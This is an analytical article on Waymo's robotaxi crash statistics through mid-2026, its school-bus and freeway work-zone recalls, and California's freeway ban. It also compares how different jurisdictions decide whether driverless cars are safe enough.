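By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%. By these figures, human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes (55 ÷ 0.948) and Waymo had 3.

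| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo announced the result as proof that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming that each prevented crash would have hurt at least one person. But 841 is an estimate and could be too high. Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's 183 would be 74% fewer, with 513 crashes avoided.

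### How much a count of three can show

The figure of 95% rests on three crashes, two around San Francisco and one around Phoenix. Another 271 million miles with exactly the same cars might have produced one, or six. Statisticians handle this by asking which long-run averages are compatible with a count of three:

- If the true average over this distance were 8.8 crashes, a count as low as three would come up only 2.5% of the time.
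- If the true average were 0.62, a count as high as three would come up only 2.5% of the time.

Averages between these limits form the *95% confidence interval*. Dividing by the 58 crashes expected from human drivers gives

0.62 ÷ 58 = 1.1% and 8.8 ÷ 58 = 15%

of the human rate, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. So the data cannot distinguish a fleet that is seven times as safe as people from one that is 90 times as safe, but they rule out luck as the explanation for the whole difference. The interval treats the 58 as exact, though, and any error in the benchmark comes on top.

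The count may also rise. Waymo's figures through December 2025 already showed three serious crashes, so it added about 100 million miles with no more. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 20, and Waymo would have had one or two at its own earlier rate. It may have been lucky, but some police reports may also have been missing when it published, and Waymo marks those cases as "unknown".

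A June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, could add to the count. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If late reports doubled the count to six, the reduction would still be 90%.

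### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough to give a statistically significant result. The national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would produce about three deaths over 271 million miles, though the rate on city streets might be somewhat higher or lower.

Kalra and Paddock's simplest test required 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, with at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned into a car park, was thrown in front of another car and died, according to Understanding AI. Even if that were the only death, the record would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, because a fleet with the average human death rate would have one death or none over this distance about a fifth of the time.

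The evidence that Waymo's cars prevent deaths is therefore indirect. The best evidence is the fall in serious injuries, because the crashes that seriously injure people are similar to those that kill them. Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the car and the people around it, and Waymo built the test itself. The cars very likely cause fewer deaths than human drivers would on the same streets, but nobody can yet say how many fewer.

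### Who hit whom

Human drivers seem to have made the main mistake in most of the 78 Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined. The crashes took place between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, while Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half of those at a stop sign or red light. In 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving one.

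Apart from the two crashes without contact, that left four in which the fault was mixed or unclear. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a human driver could have. But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly so close to a school and just outside a 15 mile-per-hour zone. In Scottsdale, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Robotaxi companies have good reason to keep their cars still after a crash, because a Cruise car once dragged a woman along the street, but staying still was the wrong response here because the wheel was on his foot.

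All these accounts come from Waymo, and the other drivers might dispute some of them. A car that brakes for no reason can also get hit from behind, and the driver behind usually gets the blame. Understanding AI found a couple of crashes that may have started that way.

Waymo's totals allow a rough check of whether sudden braking by its cars causes many rear-end crashes. The benchmark normally counts a rear-end crash between two human drivers twice, once for each car. A fleet that never ran into anyone, but got hit from behind as often as other cars, would therefore have about half the benchmark number. Waymo has had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48%. So its cars apparently almost never run into the car in front, and other drivers run into them about as often as into anyone else. If sudden braking were a major problem, the reduction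 would be smaller.

The biggest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute called this result particularly positive in a comment that Waymo (2026) published with its June update. She also thought the consistency between cities strengthened the conclusions.

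### Checks from outside

IIHS reviewed the crash reports that all the companies had sent NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that were not crashes or in which the automation was off. Judging case by case, they found that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

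This does not contradict Waymo's figure of 82%, because IIHS included many crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, it found 81% fewer.

The study is not completely independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and lists IIHS among its research partners. But at the human rate, 183 injury crashes would correspond to about 49 million miles, so an error in the mileage would overturn the result only if Waymo had reported more than five times the distance it drove.

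The results for separate cities are less tidy:

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's | Waymo's estimate, injury crashes | IIHS's estimate, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% fewer | 4% more |
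| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% fewer | Not studied |

IIHS had little data from Austin, so its result there is very weak evidence. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Waymo has noted that California police records miss many crashes that damage only property, which would make human drivers there look better than they are. But IIHS found a large reduction in Los Angeles, which is also in California. Waymo's adjustment for dense districts probably accounts for part of the gap, because it raises the San Francisco benchmark.

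Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar everywhere, so the size of the reduction depends mostly on the human benchmark. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Assigning its drivers the much lower crash rate of Los Angeles drivers cuts Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to 73%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes still leaves a 60% reduction. Both changes are harsher on Waymo than the evidence warrants.

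Insurance claims are a useful second measure because they don't depend on police reports. They also come closer than crash counts to measuring fault, since someone who claims against Waymo is saying that Waymo should pay. In a 2024 study of 3.8 million miles, researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, found property damage claims 76% below the human rate and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found reductions of 88% for property damage claims and 92% for injury claims. EVwire reports that a further Swiss Re study found similar falls in liability claims as Waymo moved into new cities.

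### Drunk drivers, new software and easy streets

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and a sober, attentive driver might fairly object to that. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the roads as they are now, including the drunk drivers on them. It also compares its software with a model of an alert driver in simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

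If alcohol played a part in 41% of serious crashes, as it does in fatal ones, removing those crashes would leave roughly 34 in the benchmark, and Waymo's 3 would be about 91% fewer. This calculation makes sober drivers look safer than they are, because it removes drinkers' crashes but keeps their miles. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, which could help explain the difference. The later Swiss Re study compared them only with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years and still found 86% fewer damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

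Although the software has changed many times since 2020, the newest miles look about as good as the older ones. Between the data updates for December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo recorded about 61 new injury crashes over 100 million additional miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 before. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.32 per million. Chance could easily produce either change. But an average over 100 million miles could hide a bad version that the company replaced within days, and it does not guarantee that the next version will be as good.

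Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison is still fair in this respect, because the human drivers in the benchmark use the same areas, but the restriction limits where the result applies. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo announced in July that it was preparing to run driverless cars in Denver, which does. It is also moving to a new generation of its system and a new car model.

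Comparing injury rates can favor Waymo because its cars have nobody inside to injure when they drive to their next passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off are down by the same 82%.

Robotaxis may also add traffic, because trips without passengers don't replace anyone's drive. If half of Waymo's miles were additional, a share chosen only for illustration, its injury crashes per mile of human driving replaced would be 64% below the human rate instead of 82%.

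### Freeways

The benchmark still covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison and plans to publish one when it has more. This gap matters because California's 2026 restrictions concerned freeways. A good record on city streets is some evidence that the system is capable, but crashes at freeway speed are more dangerous. A car that stops because its software can't handle a situation is also a much bigger hazard on a freeway, as the crash on US 101 showed.

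The crash totals Waymo expects for human drivers may be slightly too high. They equal the human crash rate on surface streets multiplied by all 271.3 million miles, which may include freeway miles, where people crash less often. Even if a tenth of the miles were on freeways and human drivers never crashed there, they would still have had 52 serious crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 94%.

A crash rate also excludes dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as a Waymo illegally passing a school bus or driving into a closed work zone.

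### Other companies

Researchers cannot extend Waymo's result to its rivals because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its mileage. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

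Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. How much those crash-free months show about safety depends on how far its cars drove. Human drivers in the parts of Austin where Waymo operates have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have only a 4% chance of having none over a million miles, so a clean record over that distance would be good evidence of safety. Over 100,000 miles the chance would be 72%, and a clean record would show almost nothing. Tesla also blacks out its description of each crash, so outsiders cannot review its crashes as they did Waymo's 78.

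Over the same months, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries, and May Mobility, which runs small fleets in several cities, reported two. These counts include cars with a safety operator on board. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the operator fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, which prevented the car from steering itself, and it hit a fire hydrant.

Even with complete data from every company, one company's record would not apply to another, because companies use different sensors and software, choose different operating conditions and have different standards for deciding when a car is ready. Uber and Waymo were both testing in the Phoenix area in 2018, but nobody could have learned from Waymo's record there that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past movements.

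China's driverless cars have covered many miles, but data on their crashes is missing. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government does not publish crash data, and its censors remove posts about driverless cars crashing or malfunctioning, according to Steven Shladover, who studies automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley. Foreigners hear only about failures too big to hide. In early April, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. An average over a hundred million ordinary miles is of little use for estimating the chance of such a widespread failure.

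## December 2025 to December 2026: Repeated failures, recalls and California's freeway orders

In December 2025, San Francisco had a milder version of Wuhan's mass stoppage. Over the next year, Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Regulators responded very differently to these failures. They were strictest about the freeway lanes, although Waymo reported no collision in the incidents that led to California's order.

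### The power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

A rough calculation shows how such requests can overwhelm the staff. If each answer takes 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 or so remote agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and ask for help at half of them, the agents receive 200 requests a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 60 a minute. (All the inputs except the 70 are invented.) On an ordinary day the same staff would have had plenty of time to spare.

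Waymo later said that the confirmation requests were a precaution from its early days, when it had far fewer cars. It promised to give the software information about power cuts so that the cars could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively.

None of the cars crashed, so crash rates do not include the failure, though a blocked street can dangerously delay an ambulance. California's regulators investigated the stoppage but did not change Waymo's permits. That decision was defensible because the cause was clear and Waymo had proposed a plausible remedy that had not yet failed.

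On April 28, 2026, California's DMV made the biggest changes to its rules since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Officials can also close an area around an emergency to driverless cars. Cars already inside must leave, and a company that fails to comply may lose part or all of its permit, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*. The DMV had proposed much of this before the December power cut. The rules would help in a similar emergency only if the cars could still move, and in December many couldn't because they were waiting for an answer.

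### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Schools recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). A pupil was still in the road in one of the Austin cases. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

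Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished correcting the software in all affected cars on November 17, 2025. It filed a formal recall covering 3,067 cars on December 10 (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). The defect could cause a car that had slowed down or stopped for a school bus to drive past it anyway (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

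The violations continued. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a *recall query* covering 2,895 cars. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the correction, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public cannot see the total and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

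Waymo's cars may have passed stopped buses illegally less often after the correction, even if most of the violations came then. NHTSA's investigation covered about a month before the correction and almost a year after it, while Waymo's service grew and schools had learned to look out for its cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars met 10,000 stopped buses before the correction and passed 20 of them illegally, then met 60,000 afterwards and passed 30 illegally. Most of the violations, 30 out of 50, would have come after the correction, but the rate would have fallen from 2 per thousand buses to 0.5.

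Even then the remedy would be incomplete, because each of the 30 cars would have broken a law that protects children. Waymo replies that it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026. This is mildly encouraging, but police can only cite a violation that someone has seen or filmed, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix…*.

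Some of the violations may not have been the software's fault. When a remote agent gave a Waymo wrong information about a school bus, the car had stopped and asked for help, and the mistake was the agent's. People on the bus would have seen the car stop and then drive on, whoever was at fault. NHTSA plans to find out what caused the later incidents. If remote staff caused many of them, Waymo would need to train them better or program the cars never to pass a bus with its stop arm out, whatever staff advise.

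### Closed ramps, cones and floods

The first serious trouble on freeways came in April 2026, five months after Waymo began carrying passengers on them, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA in June. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed in Phoenix and entered construction zones. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' ability to identify closures.

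On May 18 seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and at other times gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might, for example, have moved into the closed lane to avoid a vehicle beside it. Better cone detection would not correct this fault, because a car can detect the cones and still treat the closed lane as the safer choice.

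Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. That week the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas. It had issued a recall over flooding two weeks earlier, according to SFist (2026).

Waymo explained the freeway pause to the public in vague terms, saying it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software", according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It was much franker in the recall notice four weeks later, admitting that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that the recall, Waymo's second in two months, covered all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

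The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake. Some of the affected cars returned to freeways on June 25, and all of them had the software by June 29. Passenger rides on freeways did not resume until July 29, when Waymo restored them in Phoenix and promised them "soon" in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

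It is unclear whether California ordered the first halt. In the recall notice, Waymo attributes the decision to its own committee. In a later statement, the DMV mentioned "a prior restriction" after the May incidents but did not say who had imposed it. The state may therefore have ordered only the November halt.

Another California agency let Waymo expand between the two halts. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a wider service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and new services in Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Waymo had applied in January and added material on May 15, three days before its cars drove between the cones, according to the commission's decision letter (CPUC, 2026).

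### The November order

On November 5, a little over four months after the whole fleet had received the new software, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo came up behind Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco and tried to pass them. The officers were running a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of the incident, in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

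The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11. The public found out six days later, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite the corrections made after May, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

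A DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said that the Interstate 280 incident had also contributed to the order, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. That incident was a different kind of failure, a mistake at a traffic break outside a construction zone. It does not show that Waymo's summer software correction failed, because that software improved the response to emergency vehicles only where a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. But in both incidents the cars failed to comply with a temporary change to the road, which suggests a broader weakness.

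To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions. The DMV has not announced how much evidence it wants or when it will decide.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that the cars hit nothing. It then paused driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets, although California has no authority there. Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with seven cars making similar mistakes on the same day in May. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep collecting the evidence it needs, and it still gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

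### Why California restricted a fleet that injures few people

Waymo's cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers on the surface streets where they operate. The DMV still had good reasons to act, including that the same failure had come back after a fix.

Suppose that in July a regulator was 90% confident in Waymo's correction. Suppose also that a correction that worked would leave a 5% chance of another incursion by November, and one that did not work an 80% chance (all three numbers are invented). After the incursion on US 101, the regulator's confidence should fall to

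(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36%.

The regulator should also be less confident in the next correction, because the same company will design and test it.

Another reason was the danger to construction workers. They work on foot, sometimes with their backs to the traffic, and rely on the closure to keep cars out. Waymo reported no injuries from the incursion in November, and its recall notice lists none from the spring. That makes 16 incursions without a known injury, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If each incursion had a 17% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 16 of them unharmed:

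(1 − 0.17)^16 ≈ 0.05.

So the record is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about one in six per incursion. That figure assumes the 16 incursions were independent, although they happened on only four days. If each day is counted as a single trial, the risk could be as high as 53%. The true risk is probably much lower than either figure, but a regulator could not conclude that from the record alone.

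The shared software makes the problem worse, because if one Waymo misreads a row of cones, the next probably will too. The number of cars that mistakenly enter a closure therefore depends partly on how many Waymos arrive before someone notices, and Waymo is adding cars quickly.

A harmless warning went unheeded before the Three Mile Island accident, and the incursions are the same kind of warning. An agency would have stronger statistical evidence for closing the freeways if it waited until a Waymo killed a construction worker, but closing them earlier could prevent that death.

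Repeated failure does not fully explain the order, because the school-bus violations also recurred and no regulator has taken Waymo off the road for them. The difference is partly that NHTSA was examining a recall, while the DMV controls a permit that it can change within days. Freeways are also easy to exclude from the service. School buses use the same streets as most robotaxi trips, so a similar restriction would have to stop the cars for several hours every school day, as Austin's schools had wanted.

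### The case against the order

Anyone who shares Slotkin's view of a double standard can object that the DMV gave harmless mistakes more weight than the injuries Waymo prevents. People drive into construction zones too. About 900 people died in construction-zone crashes in the United States in 2023, nearly all of them in crashes involving a human-driven vehicle, and no state responded by closing its freeways to human drivers.

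This objection has some force. Police record crashes, but nobody systematically counts the drivers who stray past cones and drive out unharmed, so the DMV cannot show that Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often per mile than people do. The three cars in one closure suggest that they might, but confirming it would require Waymo's freeway mileage and a count of human incursions.

Fleet growth also makes the record look worse. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week in February and more than 500,000 in November, and it had expanded to 15 metropolitan areas. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the expansion to the new situations Waymo's cars keep encountering. Even if the cars failed as often per mile as before, people would hear about more failures each month.

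The objection is weaker on the number of injuries that the freeways' closure allows. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 3.1 per million. Suppose that a tenth of its four million miles a week had been on freeways, that its advantage there was just as large and that human drivers took over every one of those miles. A year without freeways would then lead to

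0.4 million × 52 × 3.1 ≈ 64 more injury crashes

across all its markets. The real number is probably far smaller. People crash less often per mile on freeways, so there are fewer crashes to avoid, and Waymo still carries many of the same passengers by slower routes. Some passengers will switch to a car with a driver because the trip takes longer, and a few of them may be hurt as a result. Against this, the DMV had to set the chance that a car would hit a group of workers at freeway speed. On these figures the restriction is a reasonable precaution if it lasts for months, but its cost grows the longer it lasts, particularly if Waymo corrects the fault and the DMV is slow to check.

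Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, takes a position between the two sides. He told Sataua that people expect a driverless car to work perfectly when they get in, and that they shouldn't. But he also thinks that companies that want to expand need cars "magnitudes safer" than human drivers, and that they would earn more trust by being open about what their cars cannot yet do. Waymo missed a chance to do that with its vague statement in May.

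### A crash that people wrongly blamed on software

Regulators can also go wrong by acting on a mistaken account of a crash. After a Tesla crashed in Katy, Texas, in 2026, people at first blamed its software. Investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator.

Tesla's driver assistance lets a driver override the chosen speed by pressing the accelerator. The software can therefore be on during a crash that the driver caused, and a bystander, or even the driver, may mistakenly blame the software. Settling the question usually requires the car's data, which the manufacturer often has before anyone else. An official who had restricted the software based on the first reports would have acted against the wrong cause.

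The Katy crash is a good reason to wait for the data, but it does not count against California's order. Waymo's cars had nobody inside who could press a pedal, and the company had told NHTSA in June that its software had caused the incursions in May. Waymo did not dispute that three more cars had entered the closure on US 101. The remaining dispute was over how much danger they had created, which the cars' data can show only in part, because the danger depended on where the workers were standing.

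## 2024 to 2026: Who decides what is safe enough

None of the main laws on driverless cars sets a binding limit on how many crashes a fleet may have. Most compare the car with a human driver, but lawmakers disagree about how good that driver should be, and about whether to allow a car that is safe on average but dangerous in one kind of place. They also disagree about who should make the final decision. In the United States, a company can put a driverless car on the road without federal approval of how it drives, but a state agency can take it off the road within days.

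### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a standard "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without driverless cars. Ministers cannot authorise any car under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

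The government published a draft in June 2026 and chose the lower of the two safety levels the Act allows, "equivalent to" a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that companies had said nobody could define or measure anything higher. The department also expected a stricter British rule to delay the cars and any safety benefits they bring. A careful and competent driver is still safer than the average one, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

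British law already judges human drivers by this standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out, but courts apply it to one driver's conduct at a time. It can't be turned into a crash rate for a fleet, because nobody records the mileage of careful drivers alone. The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions. For some years, British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The crashes would also come to light only after the minister had authorised the cars.

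The ten draft principles describe good driving. A car should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond to instructions from emergency services and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Examiners can test much of this before the car carries passengers. The department assumes that a fleet that behaves well will also crash less. That is plausible, but a car could pass every test and still have a fault that appears once in a million miles.

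For cars that keep themselves in lane, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Companies must present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have an audited system for managing safety, keep monitoring their cars after release and fit them with a data recorder, according to UN News (2026). Britain expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027. Under the procedure set out by the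 United Nations (2026), it will apply in every country that belongs to the underlying agreement and has neither objected nor opted out. The United States does not belong to the agreement.

### Total harm

In 2017, by contrast, a German ethics commission advised the transport ministry to license automated driving only if it was expected to produce "a positive balance of risks", meaning less harm overall than human driving. Most supporters of driverless cars have something like this *positive risk balance* in mind, and Waymo would very probably meet that standard on the streets where it has a driving record.

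The commission's advice is not law, but Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles also requires the car to obey traffic law by itself. A federal agency must approve the vehicle and a state authority must approve the area where it will drive, so a good average safety record is not enough there either.

The European Union's 2022 regulation forbids unreasonable risk, which it defines as a higher overall risk than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. As a guide, it suggests one death per ten million hours of operation, though companies may propose other criteria. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, nearly three times the distance Americans drive per death.

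### Self-certification and the Cybercab

American federal law requires no comparable test before a car goes on the road. The vehicle safety law of 1966 is supposed to protect the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents", but manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA looks for problems afterwards. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well software drives.

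Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows how NHTSA checks a certification. Tesla told the agency that the car met every applicable standard, and put the first few into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 cars and examines the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, especially how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. A manufacturer might reason, for instance, that a rule about the driver's mirrors does not apply to a car with no driver.

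Zoox took the slower route of applying for an exemption for its own unconventional vehicle. In July NHTSA allowed it to run 2,500 of them for two years under closer oversight, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Tesla's passengers could ride in the Cybercab before NHTSA had examined the paperwork. If Tesla has misread the standards, NHTSA can require a recall, but that would come too late to protect people who had already taken a ride. Self-certification does allow a sound new design onto the road without waiting for official approval.

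The Cybercab inquiry concerns equipment, so it may well end without establishing whether the car drives well. NHTSA plans to fill that gap. On the day NHTSA opened the inquiry, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, cautions that the strategy creates no binding obligations. NHTSA is still drafting the notice that would start the process of writing such a standard.

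Smith told the senators in February 2026 that a company in China has to negotiate with each city separately for permission to run cars without a safety driver. So the standard may vary between cities. Without published crash data, outsiders cannot tell how strict each city's standard is.

### One fleet under different laws

Imagine a fleet that has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same miles, but three times as many in freeway work zones:

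| Injury crashes | Human drivers | The fleet |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | 900 | 130 |
| Freeways, outside work zones | 80 | 10 |
| Freeway work zones | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

(All the numbers are invented. The work-zone figure is far worse than Waymo's record, since Waymo's cars have no known injuries from entering closures.)

| Standard | What counts | Likely result for this fleet |
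|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Total harm | Approval, because 200 is less than 1,000 |
| EU regulation | Overall risk in comparable situations | Unclear; it depends on whether a work zone is a situation of its own |
| British draft and UN regulation | The driving of a careful and competent person | Refusal, or approval for city streets only |
| US federal law | Unreasonable risk, after release | The fleet starts driving, and NHTSA may later demand a recall |
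| California | Conditions of a state permit | A permit, then a restriction once the failures appear |
| China | Each city's terms | Depends on the city |

The British minister would have some discretion, because the principles are considerations to weigh, not a checklist. But a fleet that triples the danger to construction workers would be hard to reconcile with a principle against disproportionate risk to any group.

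The disagreement is over whether safety in one place can make up for danger in another. Someone who cares only about the total number of crashes will accept 40 more in work zones in return for 840 fewer elsewhere. The workers could reasonably object that this trade is unnecessary. The company could keep its cars out of work zones until it fixes the fault, and nearly all the benefit would remain.

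### California's permits

California's DMV can suspend or revoke a company's driverless permit if it finds that the cars are not safe for public operation or that the company has misrepresented safety information. It used both grounds against Cruise. In August 2023 the DMV had sought a milder measure, asking Cruise to halve its fleet. Rules from April 2026 let the DMV impose narrower limits itself, such as limits on fleet size, roads, speeds or weather. Its November freeway order is one such limit.

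Getting a permit back is less predictable. When the DMV suspended Cruise, it set no time limit and said reinstatement would depend on the company meeting the department's requirements. The DMV also has not published how many tests or miles it wants from Waymo.

The arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths gives an idea of what a published target might look like. Suppose the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the corrected software wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000. The software would have to handle

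−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 3,000 closures

without a mistake. If Waymo's test cars, with specialists at the wheel, met 200 closures a night between them (an invented figure), they would need 15 nights. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 4,700 closures.

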